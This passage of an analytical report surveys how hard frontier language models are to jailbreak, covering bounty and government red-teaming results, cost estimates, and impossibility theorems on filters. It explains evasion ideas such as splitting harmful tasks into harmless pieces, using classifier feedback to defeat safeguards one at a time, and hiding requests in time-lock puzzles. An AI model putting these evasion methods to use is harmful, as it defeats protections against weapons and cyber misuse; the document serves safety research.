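| January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Constitutional Classifiers++; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty participants | 1,736 hours in total, 30 of them for the one serious flaw | No technique answered all eight questions in enough detail | Cunningham and colleagues |
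| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5; cyberattacks | AISI's experts | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak | The Decoder |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Testers before launch | Thousands of hours in total | The US government learned of a way around the safeguards within three days of launch | Anthropic |
| June and July 2026 | GPT-5.6; cyberattacks and biology | Four private firms with inside information | More than a month | Weaknesses found, all fixed before launch | OpenAI |
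| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6; cyberattacks | AISI's experts with inside information | Often a matter of hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra; mainly cyberattacks | Four private firms with inside information | No hours given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |

### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

In its first bounty programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but they were testing the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The public challenge used the later version, which hardly raised the refusal rate. Participants broke it after about five days, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. Participants spent a similar total number of hours on each test, so the less restrictive filter probably explains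 much of the difference, although the second test also had almost twice as many participants.

For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give. Participants found one such technique, but it didn't get answers to all eight questions in that much detail, so Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak.

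The claim depends on the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues define one as a jailbreak that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. A technique that gets answers to six of eight questions clearly meets that definition. It also reaches the 75% that FAR.AI required for its leaderboard, though FAR.AI used other questions and judged the answers differently. Anthropic's result is good evidence that no participant got every answer, but weaker evidence that no participant got enough to be dangerous.

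The same paper gives results for three earlier designs:

| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Techniques that answered all eight questions | Discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
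| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

The final system has the lowest rate of serious flaws per query, but the numbers are small. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If finds arrive independently, the chance of seeing one or none is then

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

So a system no better than the old pair would do this well about one time in eight. The final system is probably more robust, because it also fixes known weaknesses in the old design, but the red-teaming alone doesn't show that.

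A zero in the fourth column also doesn't prove that a system has no universal jailbreaks. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system received only about a third as many queries as the cascade did in the bounty programme.

### From minutes to hours, and then?

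In AISI's best-known result, the time skilled testers needed to defeat a model's safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. It adds that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, including separate classifiers and extra training. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which fits the large differences FAR.AI later found between leading models.

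Developers have also concentrated their effort on a few subjects. AISI's testers needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. These times differ by a factor of about 30, so a single figure would not describe the whole model well.

Another 40-fold increase would have raised the time from 7 hours to 280, but AISI's published results for 2026 include nothing like that. The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including those in long agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

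AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI improved it. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported technique, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

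These times don't prove that progress has stopped. Cyber requests are harder to police than most because so many have legitimate uses, and the models in the 40-fold comparison may have come from a different developer. Testers also improve. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, so the time could stay at six hours even as both safeguards and attacks get better.

The repeated rounds provide evidence on whether jailbreaks are rare or plentiful. If a system has n weaknesses that are all equally hard to find, the average time to find the first is proportional to 1/n. Fixing one of two weaknesses therefore doubles the average time an attacker needs, while fixing one of a hundred adds about 1%. OpenAI doesn't publish the time for each round, but AISI kept succeeding after the fixes, which suggests that GPT-5.6 had many weaknesses within reach of experts. Barton-Cooper and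 Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but a fix helps much less if attackers can find another jailbreak within a few hours.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic says Fable 5 had thousands of hours of testing before its launch, but the report from Amazon's researchers reached the US government within three days of the release. Anthropic considered their technique narrow, so it doesn't contradict a claim about universal jailbreaks, but it shows that even this much testing can miss weaknesses that another group can find.

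Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent looking. The criteria may also have been stricter than those for GPT-5.6. When outside firms tested that model, an attack passed the first screening if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed whether an attack unlocked behaviour its policies forbid, and then whether the model could still do demanding work such as writing exploits. That is a sensible way to judge danger, but a technique that counted as a finding for GPT-5.6 in July might not have counted for Astra in September.

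In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. It says it added protections against them and continues to test those protections. The system card lists no jailbreak testing by AISI. AISI's index of posts up to late October 2026 includes one on how Astra behaves in simulated attacks, but none of the titles mentions a jailbreak time for Astra or Fable 5.

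Other evidence suggests that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without classifiers, Astra refused 97.3% of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI designed these prompts to defeat its earlier models, which exaggerates the gap. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over a conversation. SecureBio found that, with the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

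GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that followed, run with the safeguards OpenAI built for GPT-5.6. Without classifiers, Sol refused 79.8% of the fixed cyber prompts and Luna refused 87.5%, compared with 91.5% for Astra. These percentages can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to defeat the models. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

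### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in each domain and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI found one in every round. AISI's reported rounds took place before launch, while FAR.AI tested the public product after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported. Those fixes may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

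FAR.AI's fixed attacks came mostly from public material, which a developer can train against, whereas AISI's experts could design new attacks for this one system. They also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

Such feedback can save an enormous amount of work. Imagine an attack with three parts, each of which has to get past a different safeguard, and suppose one in 50 versions of each part works. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded has to find the right combination by chance, which takes on average

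50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 attempts

An attacker who learns which safeguard blocked him can work on them one at a time and defeat all three in about 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 attempts. Real safeguards aren't this separable, and ordinary customers get some feedback, since a refusal by the model often looks different from a block. But the example shows how a system can stop every attack in a large fixed collection and still be defeated by an informed expert in an afternoon.

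### What does an hour of testing measure?

Testers vary so much in skill that their total hours can be misleading. The 339 people in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 11 hours each on average, and the 183 in the earlier bounty about 16. In the later tests of the old pair of classifiers, the people who found techniques that got all eight questions answered needed 27 hours on average. Most participants in the 2025 tests probably stopped well before 27 hours. A thousand people trying for three hours each may therefore learn less about a safeguard than ten specialists working for two months each, though both groups spend roughly 3,000 hours.

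These times are rough. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours from computer logs, in five-minute blocks, while the testers reported how long individual flaws took to find. Participants made about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds. Few people can write and assess a careful attack that quickly, so software presumably sent many of the attempts.

Automation makes human hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the best one barely reduced the share of tasks the model solved in a cybersecurity test, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at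 first and none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

AISI's experts nevertheless found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. People and software evidently find different weaknesses, and neither number alone measures the effort an attacker needs. A useful record would give the hours of human work, the number of queries and the computing power used. OpenAI's figure of 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra covers only one part of its automated testing and leaves out the computing power the attacking models used.

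Inside information usually makes the reported time shorter than an outsider would need. OpenAI let its testers see more of the safeguards than any customer can. Authorised testers can also keep going after hundreds of blocked attempts, whereas a criminal risks losing his account. At the pace of Anthropic's bounty participants, six hours would mean almost 700 attempts. But criminals have no launch date to meet, and they can buy a working technique instead of finding one themselves.

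The hours testers need to find a jailbreak also apply only to the version they tested. If the developer fixes the jailbreak before release, that time doesn't show how long the released version would take to break. The same experts would have to start again after the final fix to measure that. AISI couldn't check the last update to GPT-5.5, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI published only AISI's expectation that further testing would succeed.

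### A rough price for expert time

Suppose a skilled tester costs $200 an hour. Leave out computing costs and closed accounts, and assume that the attacker has the same help as the testers did. The times to a successful attack then convert as follows:

| Successful attack | Time | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier of two unnamed models | 10 minutes | About $33 |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | $1,200 |
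| AISI, later of two unnamed models | 7 hours | $1,400 |
| Bounty participant, one serious flaw in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 30 hours | $6,000 |
| Bounty participant, all eight questions with the exchange classifier | 100 hours | $20,000 |

The $200 hourly rate is an assumption, and doubling it would double every cost. The figures also leave out testers who failed, so they are too low for anyone who can't be sure of success. If only one in ten capable people finds a flaw within 30 hours, an employer hiring them one at a time should expect to spend about $60,000. Testing on Constitutional Classifiers++ took 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw, which would put the cost of that flaw at about $347,000. That is probably too high, since many of the participants weren't experts who would charge $200 an hour.

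Prizes can buy the same labour for far less. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour, because most participants received nothing. A criminal group could hardly advertise such a contest openly, but it can use the methods that hobbyists publish for free.

The labour needed to develop a software exploit is a fairer comparison than its market price, which also reflects scarcity. In RAND's study of zero-days, the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. At eight hours a day and the same $200 an hour, that is about $35,000, not counting the time to find the flaw. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took about 3% as much labour, and the most expensive technique in the table took a little over half as much. RAND's data end in 2016, and AI has since sped up much of exploit development, so the gap may be smaller now.

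### Claims by independent jailbreakers

People outside any testing programme often announce jailbreaks within days of a release. In *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks*, a podcast episode from the week after Fable 5's launch, Wilson (2026) says that jailbreakers had got around at least some of the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, made further claims in July 2026. The record above leaves these claims out because they should count as unverified until the developer or an independent tester confirms them.

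A screenshot of a forbidden answer proves little about a system with several layers of defense. The answer may be wrong, or it may concern one of the harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin. If someone cropped out the notice saying so, an answer credited to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8, which handles Fable 5's blocked cyber requests. A single answer also doesn't show whether the technique works on other requests or how many attempts failed before it.

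To confirm a claim, someone would have to repeat the technique on an identified version of the product, try it on requests that its inventor hadn't chosen, and have a specialist judge the answers. Comparing the result with AISI's would also require a record of the inventor's hours and tools. Claims are harder to confirm because the weapons-related bounty programmes are secret, so a confirmed jailbreak may remain private while unconfirmed ones circulate. Public claims can alert a developer to a possible weakness, but they can't show how often serious jailbreaks occur.

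## Does theory rule out a safeguard that cannot be defeated?

AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, even after OpenAI's fixes. Several theorems rule out particular kinds of perfect safeguard, but none predicts how long testers would keep finding jailbreaks. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the definition of harm. Most prove only that a successful attack exists, not that anyone could find it.

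The headlines have made stronger claims. In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof that some prompt can always make an AI system break its rules. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described a different proof in similar terms.

### How a rare behaviour becomes likely

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of bad answer only a few times in a billion. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, some prompt will make the model give such answers nearly every time.

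They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved (P−) and one well behaved (P+):

P = α × P− + (1 − α) × P+

The weight α is the bad generator's share before anyone types a prompt. Safety training can make α tiny, but the theorem assumes that it stays above zero. The theorem also assumes that the two generators remain easy to tell apart. In text from the bad generator, each further sentence must fit that generator better than the good one by an average of at least β, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

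A prompt then works like evidence that favours one hypothesis over another:

odds of the bad generator after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P−(prompt) / P+(prompt)

Each sentence taken from the bad generator multiplies these odds by roughly e^β, so even tiny odds grow quickly. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1. To bring the model's average score within ε of the bad generator's level, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

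length = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α at two in a billion, the guaranteed length is about 4.7 sentences. Training that made the behaviour another 20,000 times rarer would add only two sentences. Generating 100 answers and releasing the best-behaved one would add less than one. A standing safety instruction helps more, because the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

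Wolf and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the bad generator from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and drew prompts from that. The original model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences of prompting, roughly as the formula predicted. They also estimated that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pretrained one, so they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

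The theorem helps explain why a low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use gives so little protection against an attacker. It is weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge, because the behaviours in the experiments were attitudes, such as hostility to immigration, which a model can express without special expertise. An attacker also can't draw prompts from the bad generator inside a hosted model, and has to use a stand-in that may not be close enough. The theorem doesn't cover an external filter that can block every answer.

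*Mission Impossible* (2024) takes a statistical approach to the same problem. It assumes that alignment leaves harmful knowledge from pretraining in place and that the attacker has limited power to change the model's output, then derives a lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak. Because the attacker's power is limited, this result comes closer to describing how difficult a jailbreak is than a proof that a jailbreaking prompt exists does. But calculating the bound for a real product requires measuring the attacker's power over that product's output.

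### Judging text by what it means

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that this limits filters on language models, which can write programs, because no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless by what they would do.

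Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a filter perfect if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They prove that, if the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. This is because a perfect filter would provide such an algorithm, and any such algorithm could be used as the filter.

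If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for guardrails that check an agent's programs before they run, and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program.

A filter that is wrong about infinitely many texts may still work well in practice, because its errors could all be on texts longer than an encyclopaedia, where no customer would notice them. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. Some rules, such as the Purple Problem's ban on a single word, are decidable and so can be enforced perfectly. Any fixed rule about texts of limited length is also decidable, because a finite list of forbidden texts would settle every case, although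 nobody could write out such a list.

Glukhov and colleagues proved a second theorem that does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose two friends agree that a postcard about rain means the surprise party is on Friday, and one about sunshine means Saturday. A postal censor who doesn't know the code can't stop the news by reading postcards, because any innocent-looking sentence might carry it. A filter that sees only a model's answers has the same problem. If the model will apply any code the user specifies, and the filter doesn't know which one the user chose, the filter has to permit every text or none.

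This doesn't contradict Amer and colleagues, because they treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, whereas Glukhov and colleagues count a text as forbidden if its reader can decode it into something forbidden.

In practice the user has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer also reads that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their second theorem doesn't cover such filters. But the filter would still have to work out what the instructions do, and no general method can do that for every program. The theorem counts most against filters that read only the answer, a design Anthropic has since replaced.

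### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A filter can judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. A company might forbid its model to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. A customer could then ask in one conversation how to crease a sheet down the middle, in another how to fold two corners to a centre line, and in a third how to fold a flap back on itself. Each answer could help someone make a birthday card, but together they explain how to make the aeroplane. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination, and a rule that banned every piece would ban most uses of paper.

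The customer has to know which folds he needs and in what order. An attacker who knows this much about his own task may learn very little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point with the alphabet. Someone could assemble any forbidden text from a model that supplies single letters, but only if he already had the text. Splitting a task is most dangerous when the attacker understands the overall plan but lacks the skill to carry out the parts, or when the model will also provide the plan.

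They also describe an extreme case in which a filter allows a model only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still, in theory, extract any forbidden text by asking about it one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. Each question would have to get past any filter on prompts, and the company's logs would contain 16,000 unusual questions, so monitoring could make the attack impractical.

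Glukhov and colleagues admit that the practical risk is hard to assess except case by case. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access control and user monitoring, rather than expect better classifiers alone to solve it.

### Locks that open too late for the filter

A filter has to check all of a product's traffic, so companies usually make it smaller and faster than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make a prompt filter useless.

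Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles. These let someone lock a message quickly in such a way that opening it takes a set amount of computing. The standard puzzle relies on repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number r. To open the lock, a computer squares r, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that remainder, and so on, t times in all. The result is

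r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker has a shortcut because he knows that 77 is 7 × 11. He can divide the exponent 2^10 by 6 × 10, use the remainder, 4, as the new exponent, and work out 2^4 = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, however many computers they have.

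Suppose a filter can run for a million steps on each prompt and the model can run for 100 million. If a lock takes ten million steps to open, the model can read the message inside but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues prove that a prompt can carry a locked message and still be indistinguishable from an ordinary prompt to any sufficiently fast filter. Such a filter can't stop these prompts without also blocking ordinary ones.

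The proof needs a model that finds the hidden message, decodes it and follows it. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They have therefore shown that no fast external filter can protect some possible models, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Quanta Magazine concludes that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which goes further than the theorem.

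Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often turn out to be real. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. There is some evidence of this in language models too. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and others hid requests in a much simpler puzzle, which several companies' models could solve but their filters couldn't. A slightly more capable filter could have solved that puzzle, but an attacker can lengthen a time-lock until the model is only just able to solve it.

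An output filter can catch a request that a prompt filter misses, for example when the model unlocks the request and then gives the paper-aeroplane folds in plain English. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem on the limits of output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But the theorem assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the answer, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan with subtly harmful consequences than to a recipe.

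### Do the 2026 theorems change the picture?

NIST's announcement concerned a proof by one of its senior scientists. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements cannot be proved from a fixed set of mathematical rules. IEEE Security & Privacy published the work in May 2026. Vassilev criticises Wolf and Glukhov for strong assumptions that may not hold in practice, and claims to assume only that AI systems compute.

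His proof concerns statements of the form "no program of length n or less can output this forbidden prompt". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it. When n is large enough, this program is itself shorter than n, which contradicts the statement that was proved. So the checker can never prove any such statement for that n.

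The argument is familiar in logic, but it doesn't show that some prompt must evade the guardrails. A filter can recognise a prompt as forbidden without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, Vassilev's theorem applies to a rule that forbids every prompt containing the word "purple", because there are infinitely many such prompts, but a filter that simply searches for the word blocks them all. Amer and colleagues' requirement that an algorithm can decide whether the rule has been broken is a better guide to whether perfect enforcement is possible.

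*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. A wrapper cannot eliminate every failure if it keeps harmless prompts useful and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts remain similar after rewriting. The intuition is that if prompts lie on a line from harmless to harmful, a wrapper that leaves every harmless prompt unchanged and never treats neighbours very differently must also leave the prompt on the border unchanged. A classifier that blocks prompts avoids this problem because it can pass one prompt and block its neighbour.

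There are also theorems about defences. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses a family of defences that randomly alter several copies of a prompt, run each through the model and combine the results. If the defence uses the majority result from nine copies, and each alteration has an 80% chance of spoiling the attack, the attack succeeds only about 2% of the time. But an attack that relies on meaning, such as a persuasive story, may survive small changes of wording. If each alteration has only a 10% chance of spoiling it, the majority vote raises the attack's success rate from 90% to about 99.9%.

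Something like this can happen in practice. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested six defences on six models and found that the defences' assumptions largely failed against attacks that relied on meaning. One smoothing defence increased attack success on Phi-4 by 14%. Another defence used a provably optimal method to detect drift in conversations, but 87.9% of the successful multi-turn jailbreaks never triggered it. A security proof applies only when its assumptions about the attacker hold, and an impossibility proof likewise depends on its assumptions about the model.

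### Does "not perfect" mean "not secure"?

Rice's theorem applies to software as much as to language models, so no algorithm can verify every program. Engineers have still proved particular programs correct, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel. They can do this because the theorem covers all possible programs, and they can choose to write ones they can check. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects even some safe programs because it can't verify them. Browsers are hard to attack even though nobody has proved them correct.

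Developers of language models have less room to do the same. The lack of an exact definition of harmful help is a bigger obstacle for them than undecidability, because they can't prove that a safeguard prevents harmful help without defining it exactly.

Concluding that a system is insecure because an attack exists also leaves out the effort the attack takes. Every combination lock has a code that opens it. A four-digit lock has 10,000 codes, and a thief could try them all in a day. With 20 digits, a machine that tried a billion codes a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

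To call a system secure, one needs a lower bound on the attacker's cost, meaning evidence that a break takes at least a certain amount of work. None of the impossibility results provides one. Some of them do put a ceiling on part of the cost, and that is worse news for defenders than existence alone:

| Result | What it establishes about the attacker's cost |
|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | A fairly short prompt is enough, but finding it may be hard |
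| *Mission Impossible* | An attacker with limited power has at least a certain chance of a jailbreak |
| Glukhov and colleagues, coded answers | Only that no output filter can rule out a hidden meaning |
| Glukhov and colleagues, split tasks | The number of questions grows with the number of pieces, and the attacker must know how they fit together |
| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | Attack prompts are cheap to make, for a model built to obey them |
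| Amer and colleagues | Nothing, only that errors exist |
| Vassilev | Nothing |
| *The Defense Trilemma* | Nothing, only that some failure remains |

Blind search is hopeless even for fairly short prompts, because with about 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^250 prompts of 50 tokens. AISI's testers needed only hours because they searched intelligently, which works only if the safeguard has weaknesses that people can find. We know from observation that jailbreaks take little effort today, and making them take a thousand times as much wouldn't contradict any of these theorems.

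Vassilev draws much the same practical lesson from his own proof, which, as he points out, includes no method for constructing an attack. He told NIST that the goal is to reach a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and compared the remaining attacks to zero-days. He recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He also thinks the job is harder than in software, because attackers can use human language to hide what they want in practically limitless ways.

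### What falls outside the theorems

Several of these results would not apply if developers removed dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers training that weakens a behaviour without eliminating it. *Mission Impossible* assumes that the harmful knowledge survives alignment, and Vassilev limits his claim to systems that contain the undesirable information. A prompt may still get a model to comply with a request for a dangerous recipe, but a model that never learned the recipe will probably give a wrong one.

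In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about private data. They argue that hiding from users what a model has learned conflicts with making the model useful, so developers should leave private data out of training, or train a separate model on it and let only authorised people see that model's output.

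Removal works better for facts than for skills. A developer might leave papers about one dangerous pathogen out of the training data, and the model would lose little else. But attackers and defenders both need the skill of finding software flaws, so a model without it could not help defenders find them. A model may also regain missing facts, since it can look them up online and an attacker can paste them into the prompt.

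Ball and colleagues' theorem about time-locks would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, because the filter could open any lock the model could. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would take about as many resources as the model and would itself need aligning. Their theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A probe has that access, so it could in principle detect a request after the model has unlocked it. But a defence that the theorem doesn't rule out may still fail, and attackers have fooled probes with ordinary stories.

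Restricting who may ask avoids the need to judge meaning, because a program can check exactly whether an account is on a list of approved users. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controls of this kind. They also consider an extreme version in which the developer allows only prompts and answers it has approved in advance. That would be safe if someone checked every combination, but the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

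Amer and colleagues prove that when a model acts through tools, a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. Such a monitor lets a company reliably prevent an agent from deleting files, even though no filter can predict what every program the agent writes will do.

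## What tests have been proposed for calling jailbreaking solved?

No theorem rules out making jailbreaks very difficult, but people disagree about how difficult they must be for the problem to count as solved. The proposed tests range from requiring that no attack ever succeeds to accepting a written argument that the remaining danger is tolerable. A developer with a weak safeguard could pass any of these tests under some conditions.

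### Not one successful attack

Hardly anyone proposes zero successful jailbreaks as a practical target, but one view of the danger implies it. A commenter on John David Pressman's 2024 prediction market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, explained that people in AI safety usually reject partial solutions because they think a single working jailbreak of a superintelligent model could give an attacker information "that destroys everything". The commenter wasn't a fan of this view but thought it reasonable to judge defences by it, because it is the main view on which jailbreaks matter.

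Testing can't show that a safeguard meets this standard, because even after a very long run of failed attacks, the true success rate could be small but not zero. No system seems close to meeting it anyway. In December 2025 AISI reported that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

The easiest way to pass the test is to build a model that refuses everything. A developer could also define the forbidden answers so narrowly that almost nothing counts as a successful jailbreak. Even Chrome and Linux would fail the test. It also doesn't measure progress, since a safeguard that lasts ten years fails just as one that lasts ten minutes does.

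### Carlini's standard

Nicholas Carlini's criterion allows for imperfection. It belongs to a set of about 30 forecasting questions that Carlini published in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), because he thought people's confident predictions about AI were usually too vague to refute. In *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, a model passes if it meets three conditions:

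- Researchers have not written papers that show how to break it.
- People generally agree that breaking it is hard.
- It has been out for a while.

Linux and Chrome, Carlini's own examples, would fail the condition about papers if it were read literally, because researchers regularly publish flaws in both, usually after a fix is available. He presumably means that no published method works on an up-to-date version, but someone has to settle this before the question can have a clear answer. The other two conditions also depend on judgement, because he doesn't say whose agreement counts or how long "a while" is.

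The question covers more than jailbreaking as most studies define it. Carlini counts any attempt to get a model to do something it wasn't supposed to do, and the title also mentions prompt injection. A model could therefore never reveal information about chemical weapons and still fail because a stranger's email can hijack it. Prompt injection looks far from solved. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell confirming that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted, user-supplied text.

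It also covers open-weight systems, which makes it much harder to pass. Anyone who downloads a model avoids the developer's classifiers, bans and logs, and can search for weaknesses in private for as long as they like. The developer can't recall the copies, so a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on it.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it to undo its safety training. If retraining counts as breaking the model, an open-weight model can hardly pass. The comparison with software suggests that it shouldn't count. Most of Chrome's code is public, and nobody says that a person has broken Chrome by editing their own copy. Under that rule, an attacker may study the weights but has to break the unmodified model with a prompt. Recent open-weight models don't meet even this milder standard. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues,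 2025) tested eight of them with automated prompt attacks and found serious weaknesses in all eight.

Filtering the training data could protect an open-weight model in another way. The Center for AI Safety describes work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering made a model much less vulnerable to retraining meant to bring out harmful knowledge, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same. Such a model might comply with a dangerous request but give a useless answer. It would be safer, but it's unclear whether Carlini would count that as withstanding the attack.

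A developer could meet the conditions with a weak model if few researchers studied it. The weapons-related bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic are secret, so a lack of published attacks on their models is also weaker evidence of security than it would be for Linux. The condition about time in use is hard to apply because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra within a few months, which leaves outsiders little time to study a model and publish before its successor arrives.

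Carlini planned to remind participants of their forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030. *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) examined how confident participants were, because it was still too early to grade their answers. Some questions asked for a range that the participant was 90% sure would contain the answer. In Carlini's example, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could contain it. In September 2025, prices in a thinly traded play-money market on a copy of the jailbreaking question implied a 22% chance that a system would pass by January 2026 and an 83% chance by January 2030. Given how overconfident Carlini's participants were, these prices are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

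### "Solved in principle"

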